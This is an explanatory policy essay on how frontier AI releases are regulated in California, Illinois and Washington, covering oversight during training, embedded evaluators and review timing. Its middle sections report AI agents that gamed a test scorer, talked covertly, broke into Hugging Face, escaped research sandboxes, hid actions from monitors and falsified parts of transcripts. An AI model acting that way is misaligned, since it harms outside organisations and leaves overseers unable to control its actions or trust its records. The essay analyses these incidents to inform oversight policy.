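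Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay these auditors market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A June 2026 draft of the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed the changes but still called the bill premature.

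SB 813 could influence a release through the courts. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that an auditor examined the model under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. An early draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers were right to drop this, because developers would have had a strong incentive to find the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have had to rebut the presumption to win.

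AB 1405 regulates the auditors. By 1 January 2029 the state must set up a public registry, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. An auditor can't have a financial interest or relationship that would impair its independence, and the state can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later still has an incentive to be lenient.

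Neither law changes what a developer must do before its next launch. The laws may first prove useful in Illinois, where the audit duty begins on the day of California's deadline for the verification criteria. If developers choose auditors who meet those criteria, the two states will together have a duty to audit and a standard for auditors.

### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

Companies have published the required documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. Anyone can check whether a company has a framework, whether it released a transparency report by launch day, and what it has changed in its published policy.

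Checking whether the documents are true is much harder. SB 53 gives no official a right to test a model or inspect a company's records before launch. In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of the law, Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote that its approach empowers government bodies to verify the industry's claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued a year earlier that the law provides no systematic way to do this and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's text supports the critics, because it punishes false statements but leaves someone else to discover them first. The most promising way for that to happen is through the law's protection for employees who report dangers.

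The Carnegie study concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It doesn't claim that verification is working yet. Some of its authors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services. This may help them understand the law's problems better, but it doesn't make them neutral.

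The public has seen almost nothing of the incident reports. The law keeps individual reports confidential, and the first anonymised summary from the Office of Emergency Services is not due until 2027. Early in 2026 the office had no official reporting system and only listed contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

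Publication has not stopped companies from lowering their standards either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded no company above C+ and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). SB 53 allows this as long as a company explains the change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason to avoid writing test scores into a statute, but a less persuasive reason to let a company decide alone what to do when its model fails the company's own tests.

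### The threat from Washington

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to weaken the state laws by executive order. The December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register (2025), can't repeal them, but it directs several agencies to put pressure on the states:

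- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny the states that have them part of their broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
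- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that pre-empts state laws conflicting with the president's policy.

The order criticises a Colorado law on discrimination and doesn't mention SB 53, but it directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, so a First Amendment challenge is the more serious legal threat. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content, because it probably compelled them to speak on contested subjects. A developer could make the same objection to publishing its opinion of catastrophic risk. California could answer that a test result is a fact about a product, like a car's crash rating.

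The order also relies on the economic argument that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. This argument is weak against the frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold and the three states use nearly the same definitions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". A company that can afford to train a frontier model can manage the remaining differences, such as whether an incident must be reported within 72 hours or 15 days, by following the strictest rule everywhere.

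By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws. A Senate draft would do so, and would also let the federal government block unsafe models. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

For release decisions, the Senate draft's exchange of state laws for federal power could be worthwhile if that power came with testers, deadlines and a clear standard, because no state law can currently stop a launch. If Congress instead copied SB 53 into federal law and overrode all other state laws, the Illinois audit requirement would end before the first audit took place.

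## Whether release is the right moment to intervene

A federal power to block launches would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It happened while OpenAI was testing models on its own computers, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Most rules on frontier models still concentrate on release, for good reasons, but the incidents of 2026 have made it harder to defend release as the only point of control.

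### Why release is an attractive moment

When a developer is ready to launch, testers can run the finished model, attack its safeguards and compare it with its predecessor. They also know who will get access and on what terms. A month earlier, the model, its safeguards and the terms of access might all still change.

A launch also gives far more people access to the model. Suppose one person in a million would use it to attempt mass murder. The chance that a company with 5,000 employees has even one such person is about 0.5%, while 100 million customers would include about 100. The company can also supervise and dismiss its employees.

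Governments have the most leverage over a company that wants to sell something. The European Commission can't easily inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can keep the laboratory's products out of Europe. A launch is also public, whereas outsiders may never learn that a company has begun using a model internally.

A rule on release also leaves researchers free to experiment. The opinion article in the Observer argues for slowing deployment but not development. Investment and research would continue, while independent testers would examine each model before it became widely available.

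When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, it hoped to build later models from the same base model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The cancellation protected customers without ending the research, but it didn't limit what those later models could do on OpenAI's own computers.

### The July attack

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate in July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files. They also analysed about 1,300 long transcripts, largely with AI tools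 they describe as often unreliable, so the finer details are uncertain.

The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Many agents looked for a way to deceive the automatic scorer instead, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Of the agents that noted in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, some refused to take part and others carried on.

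A check at release would not have caught the model that drove the attack, because that model was for internal research only. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part on a smaller scale and copied some private data into a public dataset. GPT-5.6 had just come through a government review, and OpenAI had made it generally available two days before the break-in.

The reviewers may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI ran the July test without the safeguards its products have. It later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and control software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anyone who examined only the product could have seen a system that behaved much better than the one OpenAI was running internally.

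The July test was part of preparing for release, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a product needs. A stricter release rule would probably lead to more of these tests.

Closer supervision inside the company would have been more likely to stop the attack. An agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and an internal team noticed such access that month. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know that the agents had set up a message board. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after learning what the agents had done. The monitoring in place at the time didn't raise an alert until three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

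### Tests that went wrong elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. A check at release would have prevented these breaches only if it had covered the company's test environments as well as its models. Any breach by an unreleased model would have happened before the check, and any breach by a model already on sale would have happened after it.

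UK AISI, which runs the kind of test that a release check depends on, counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. A release check that included such a test could have revealed this behaviour if it had enough runs. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 122 runs, a check of only ten runs will miss the problem about 43% of the time. But the agents acted against real people and organisations, so the test itself exposed outsiders to the danger. A government that demands more testing before release also needs rules on how testers contain the models.

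Reviewing a model at release also does not address the risk that it is stolen earlier. Anyone who stole an unreleased model's parameters would have the model without the classifiers, monitoring and account checks that a reviewer assesses before launch. Only security during development protects against such theft.

A release decision also goes out of date quickly. GPT-6.1 Astra was nearly ready within a month of GPT-6 Astra's launch, and it behaved worse. Approval of the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one. A government could review every version separately, or it could supervise how a company trains and tests all of them.

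### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's response to the July attack gives some idea of how much earlier intervention can delay a developer's work. The company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one at a time as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest training run for longer.

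These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. The exercise also helped outsiders, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool.

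The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face incident was evidently not isolated, though the number of organisations doesn't show how serious the other incidents were.

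OpenAI says the security work has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The work also delayed some safety research, although the company moved that research to the new, more secure environments first.

### Checking before a large training run

Governments could require a check before a developer starts a large training run. On 30 November, OpenAI made a related proposal for the whole industry. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before building a system beyond the next threshold (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce this or what governments would do.

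The hard part is deciding what to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The perplexity is 4 if p is always 25% and 2 if p is always 50%, so lower is better. Developers can follow this figure throughout training, but they can't tell from it whether a model can break into a bank.

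OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that they leave out gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published results for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

An early check works better for questions that don't depend on the new model's abilities. Before the model exists, inspectors can find out whether the company protects its models' parameters from theft, isolates training from the internet and monitors every run. They can also ask the company to test that isolation with its strongest existing model.

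### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

The claims in a training safety case differ from those made before a launch. A developer about to release a model argues mainly that customers can't do serious harm with it. Before training continues, it has to argue that the training doesn't reward misbehaviour, that the model can't get out of its environment, and that staff would notice in time if it tried. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI wants to examine these claims:

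1. The team running the training writes the safety case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
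5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The last step might have helped in May, when agents first reached the internet during training. The first step alone might not have helped, because OpenAI had tested and validated the environment the agents escaped from, and a safety case written in June would probably have described it as secure. A good dissenting report could have pointed out that the company's monitors did not cover the July tests.

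The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do. This is sensible, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety-critical industries where work on a safety case begins during development and continues after deployment. But a regulator could not yet rely on safety cases for frontier AI with much confidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that the methods were at an early stage, that nobody knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and that regulators still had to build the capacity to review the arguments. OpenAI's decision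 to call its own version of a safety case an aspiration suggests that much of this is still true.

### Internal use, incidents and monitoring after release

Internal deployment is a separate step from training and carries different risks. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and its Control Room system can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction.

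Internal use can also improve the check at release. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. Better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Tests written before anyone had used the model would probably have missed some of these problems.

A government could begin by asking companies to report which models they use internally, what access the models have and how staff monitor them. This wouldn't delay research, and officials would at least know that an unreleased model was in use. But they would have to trust the company's report unless someone could go into the company and check it.

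OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern safeguards and model behaviour during training and internal use, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material from their reports, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

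Incident reporting covers every stage, and the Super Intelligence Force is considering making it mandatory. Reporting can't prevent the first accident, and it works only if companies report near misses. A rule limited to deaths and injuries would not have covered the warning signs in May. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of incidents. The Decoder reports that these researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

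Monitoring after release can detect misuse that tests missed, and it continues when the developer changes the model, but it can't cover open-weight models. Companies can evaluate a model at more than one stage, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that their policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it.

### Which rules already reach internal use

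| Rule | What it covers before release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers summarise catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | No official can stop the use |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risks from developing models with systemic risk, and serious incidents | Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers unreleased prototypes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government access for up to 30 days before partners get the model | Voluntary, and no rule on internal use |
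| White House accord | Monitoring and outside audits of controls, including during training | Voluntary |
| China's Interim Measures | Testing and filing of public services before launch | Exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public |

California's and the EU's rules go furthest, but companies have some freedom to decide what those rules mean in practice. OpenAI applies the risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" where a model might evade oversight. The July research model is an obvious candidate for such a case.

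OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers the development of models rated Critical, but the framework is the company's own policy. No American rule in the table lets an official stop an internal run, and it is doubtful that the European Commission could.

### The cost of moving earlier

Supporters of release-only rules can reasonably reply that the July attack was a security failure. Breaking into another company's computers was already illegal, and OpenAI repaired its systems without waiting for a regulator. Requiring a permit for every training run would involve officials in thousands of technical choices they may not understand and give them access to valuable secrets. It could also delay the safety research that might prevent the next attack.

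This objection is strong against licensing research but weaker against requiring companies to contain dangerous models. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses follow biosafety rules long before they have a vaccine to sell, and researchers remain free to choose their experiments. OpenAI acted quickly in July, but another of its models got out two months later. InfoCom reports that OpenAI also complains of having to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards, which a common rule would help with.

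Others would regulate only the use of AI. The same model can help a nurse or a fraudster, they argue, so the law should punish the fraud and not restrict the model. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 rested partly on a similar view, and the White House has preferred lawsuits to new rules. This approach is often adequate for ordinary harms, because the victim can identify a person or company to blame and courts can order compensation.

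Punishing malicious users is poorly suited to the July attack, because OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Hugging Face could still try to hold OpenAI responsible, but the law on such agents is unsettled, and compensation would come only after the damage.

The strongest argument for regulating only at release is that nobody can test what a model will do before it is trained. A rule based on a forecast could stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. It therefore makes sense for governments to ask about containment and monitoring early, but to wait until there is a model to test before judging whether it is fit for customers.

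A long review at release can even increase the risk inside the company. If a government made a developer wait 90 days to launch a model, the developer's staff could still use it during that time, including to build the next one. The public would be safer from misuse, but the most capable system would spend three more months inside the company, where the July attack began. Any power to delay a launch should therefore come with conditions on how the company may use the model while it waits.

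## Who should have the final say

Almost everyone in the American debate now accepts that outsiders should test frontier models. They disagree about who should decide when the testers and the developer reach different conclusions. Some would leave the decision with the developer, others would give a government agency the power to refuse release, and a third group would rely on independent evaluators. The present American system relies on security agencies that work with developers by agreement.

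### The developer

OpenAI wants much more regulation but would still let developers decide whether to launch their own models. In a blueprint published in June 2026, it proposes a federal framework in which CAISI would test models but couldn't block them. The developer would publish CAISI's findings, explain its response and then decide whether to launch. OpenAI's reason, as reprinted by the Institute for Security and Technology, is that evaluation needs many sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper".

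The Trump administration also leaves the decision with companies, mainly because it fears that a permit system would slow American developers and help China. The president praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This view has some support, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to.

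A developer collects the revenue from a launch but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. OpenAI answers that developers should remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. The Institute thinks this could work for most of the framework but not for the worst risks, because damages paid after a biological attack don't undo it. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which says CAISI can help prevent harm before it occurs, instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. But an evaluator that can't stop a launch can prevent harm only if the developer follows its advice.

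OpenAI asked for more in September, when its chief global affairs officer published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and he also wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. But he still points to the June blueprint as the way to achieve this, so OpenAI appears to want a common stopping rule without a public body that could enforce it at launch.

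### An agency that can refuse

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the opposite proposal in his June essay. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Amodei says he supported only transparency rules in earlier years because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. He thinks Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty, at least for hacking.

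An agency that can refuse a launch can also use that power to punish the president's critics and reward his friends. It is reasonable to fear this after June 2026, when Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI received a polite request. Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, offers several ways to limit the danger. The agency might have to sue the developer and persuade a judge. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. In an emergency it could act before going to court, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. If such a law had existed in June, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5.

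Other critics fear that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called President Biden's 2023 executive order a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would lead to accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. OpenAI met similar suspicion in August when it asked California to add rules to SB 53. An expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's intention.

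Lehane replies that the rules should cover only a handful of rich laboratories and leave start-ups alone. But a start-up would lose that exemption once it succeeded. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the tests to a tollbooth that a company reaches just as it tries to join the frontier.

The cost of an evaluation might be modest. If it were $5 million, it would add less than 4% to a training run of $140 million, the rough price of 10^26 operations. A delay would hurt a start-up more than the fee, because a start-up may have one product and a few months of cash, while Google can wait. The critics are right that licensing favours incumbents, though a short and predictable review would limit the advantage.

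### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while the opinion article in the Observer recommends drug approval as the model. In both aviation and pharmaceuticals, the applicant produces the evidence and a public agency judges it.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally through clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The company runs and pays for the trials, and pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a full application. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design meets published standards, and the Federal Aviation Administration lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. A government could therefore license AI systems without employing enough people to run every test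 itself.

An agency with full power to refuse a release would still need honest applicants, because it can approve a dangerous product if the applicant controls what it sees. Boeing withheld important information about a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX from the FAA, which certified the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a heart attack because of it, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. That estimate is useful because later patients will resemble those in the trial. For aircraft, the FAA expects a failure that would destroy the plane to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test for that long, so they calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts.

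A language model has no agreed dose, as a drug does, and no equivalent of an aircraft's flight hours or parts with known failure rates. Some users also look for its weaknesses, whereas patients don't look for ways to make their medicine harm other people. A jailbreak that testers missed in 3,000 attempts may work every time once someone finds it and posts it online.

AI systems also change more often than drugs. A drug keeps the same chemistry for decades and its maker needs permission for important changes, while AI developers replace models within months and adjust the safeguards in between. OpenAI's blueprint asks for clear thresholds to determine when a new version needs another evaluation, and any licensing law would have to set these thresholds too.

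Drug approval is also very slow. Amodei says drugs usually spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. He wants the FDA to move faster because he expects AI to produce many more drugs for it to review. This is compatible with his wish for stricter regulation of AI, but it shows he knows that a cautious agency can do harm by delaying useful products. Officials are seldom blamed for such delays, though they are blamed for approving harmful products.

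The case for an outside decision is stronger for AI than for drugs, because a bad drug mostly injures people who chose to take it on their doctor's advice, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Comparing AI with drugs and aviation gives good reasons to make developers prove to somebody else that a model is fit to release, but it is a poor guide to what should count as proof. An agency that demanded aviation's level of certainty today would have to refuse every frontier model.

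### Independent evaluators

Amodei would also accept private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, these evaluators would come close to having the final say. The agency could step in only if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the evaluator or the developer had found a significant risk of catastrophe. If none of these conditions applied, the agency could not intervene, even if it believed the risk was significant.

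Private evaluators can hire quickly, work for several developers and ignore a president's wishes. They have also shown some willingness to give unwelcome answers. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the research group METR found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size. But Anthropic's report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updates* dates the review to 8 May, when Anthropic's partners had already been using the stronger Mythos Preview for a month.

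Voters can't remove a private evaluator, and a developer may be able to replace one. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government must approve any private assurers and always keep the authority to act when they fail. This is a good answer, but it gives the final say back to the government.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

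Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees matched one that Amodei had just made for Anthropic. By December both companies had agreements in place:

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
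| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
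| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models and the monitoring of training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR has the best terms for an outside evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The terms improved during the talks. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders published.

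The OpenAI agreements are narrower. thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm a point.

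Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, dismissals like these make the job harder for evaluators who depend on frank conversations.

It is too early to judge the results. METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but the first appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so the access probably contributed little to that review. OpenAI signed its agreements even later. None of the published terms gives an evaluator a vote on a release.

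### Security agencies working by agreement

The system under Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA the main role and relies on companies' consent. Its supporters can point out that only intelligence agencies know what hostile governments are attempting and which American systems are exposed. Even OpenAI's blueprint says no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. A voluntary agreement also needs no new law, and the government and companies can change it as quickly as the models change.

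The threshold is classified, so a developer doesn't know what standard it has to meet. The NSA also has an interest in using the models it judges. OpenAI wants CAISI, a civilian body, to judge them instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise that would keep the order's voluntary process and its secret tests. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work,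 so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services after an outside assessment.

The other half of the proposal covers the trusted partners who get a model early. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for choosing these partners based on what an organisation does. A water company that was left out could then find out why, and why a customer the developer favours was included.

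This is the most practical of the intermediate proposals, because the institutions already exist and the criteria need no secret information. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but it says less about the assessors' independence from the government. The Defense Department would appoint them, and it also contains the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. They would therefore be much less independent of the government than of OpenAI. The plan also would not widen the order's definition of a covered model beyond hacking.

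### Staff

Whoever decides will need people who can judge the evidence, and most people who can do this work for developers. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that a House bill, the draft Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present allocation. The institute expects most of the money to go to experts and classified computing facilities, since testing a model needs far less computing than training one. METR, a non-profit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it may be able to outbid the government for the same researchers.

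How many evaluators are enough is a separate question from funding. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell replied that a large bank gets whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He sells security services, but he is surely right that six people with an employee's access would struggle to read everything an employee could read.

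The United States has only about five frontier developers, so the Institute concludes that the government could assess them directly, without first building an industry of certified private assessors. Such an industry makes sense when there are thousands of products to check.

### Conflicts of interest

None of the four candidates is neutral. A government assessor will have to hire from the developers, and its staff may hope to return to them. The Institute recommends recusal rules and a waiting period before officials can take industry jobs. The Observer article suggests that AI companies might test one another's models. A rival has the skills and a strong reason to look for faults, but it also benefits if the release is delayed.

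Private evaluators need developers' consent and sometimes their money. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and tokens. Accenture is less independent. Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses, a rule that would rightly exclude Accenture from that role at Anthropic.

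Anthropic's own framework offers better protection than its agreement with Accenture. The framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund or public money, and assigning highly rated ones at random. If one of five licensed evaluators is lenient, a developer that can choose will hire that one every time, but under random assignment it will get that one only one time in five.

### Thirty days out of seven weeks

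By Epoch AI's count, a leading model has stayed at the top for a median of about 49 days. A 30-day review is 61% of that period, but how much it hurts the developer depends on when it happens and who else has to wait.

If officials test the model while the developer is finishing it, the review need not delay the launch. If a finished model has to wait 30 days and its rivals don't, its time in the lead may shrink from 49 days to 19. If every developer has to wait 30 days, each still gets its 49 days in the lead, but the public gets each model a month later. A voluntary review can therefore hurt a cooperative developer more than a compulsory one, because its rivals may decline to take part. Even with a compulsory American review, foreign developers would still be free to catch up.

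The leading models are close enough in ability that it matters who has the final say on release. In a November roundup by the blogger Zvi, the best new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within four points of each other on a general index of ability.

The reviewers' workload is a separate problem. If five developers each released a model every 75 days, the interval between OpenAI's two Astra releases, they would launch about 24 models a year. Testing each one for 30 days would take about 730 days in total. Two teams could do this only if they worked every day of the year and the launches never bunched together, but OpenAI and Google both launched new models in November.

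OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer go ahead with a release if CAISI misses its deadline. The review would therefore be weakest when the testers were busiest, which may be when several powerful models arrive at once. The Institute suggests a time-limited extension instead. The developer would lose part of its lead if the review took an extra two weeks, but officials would have to finish their work, and nobody could launch an untested model just because the testers had a backlog.
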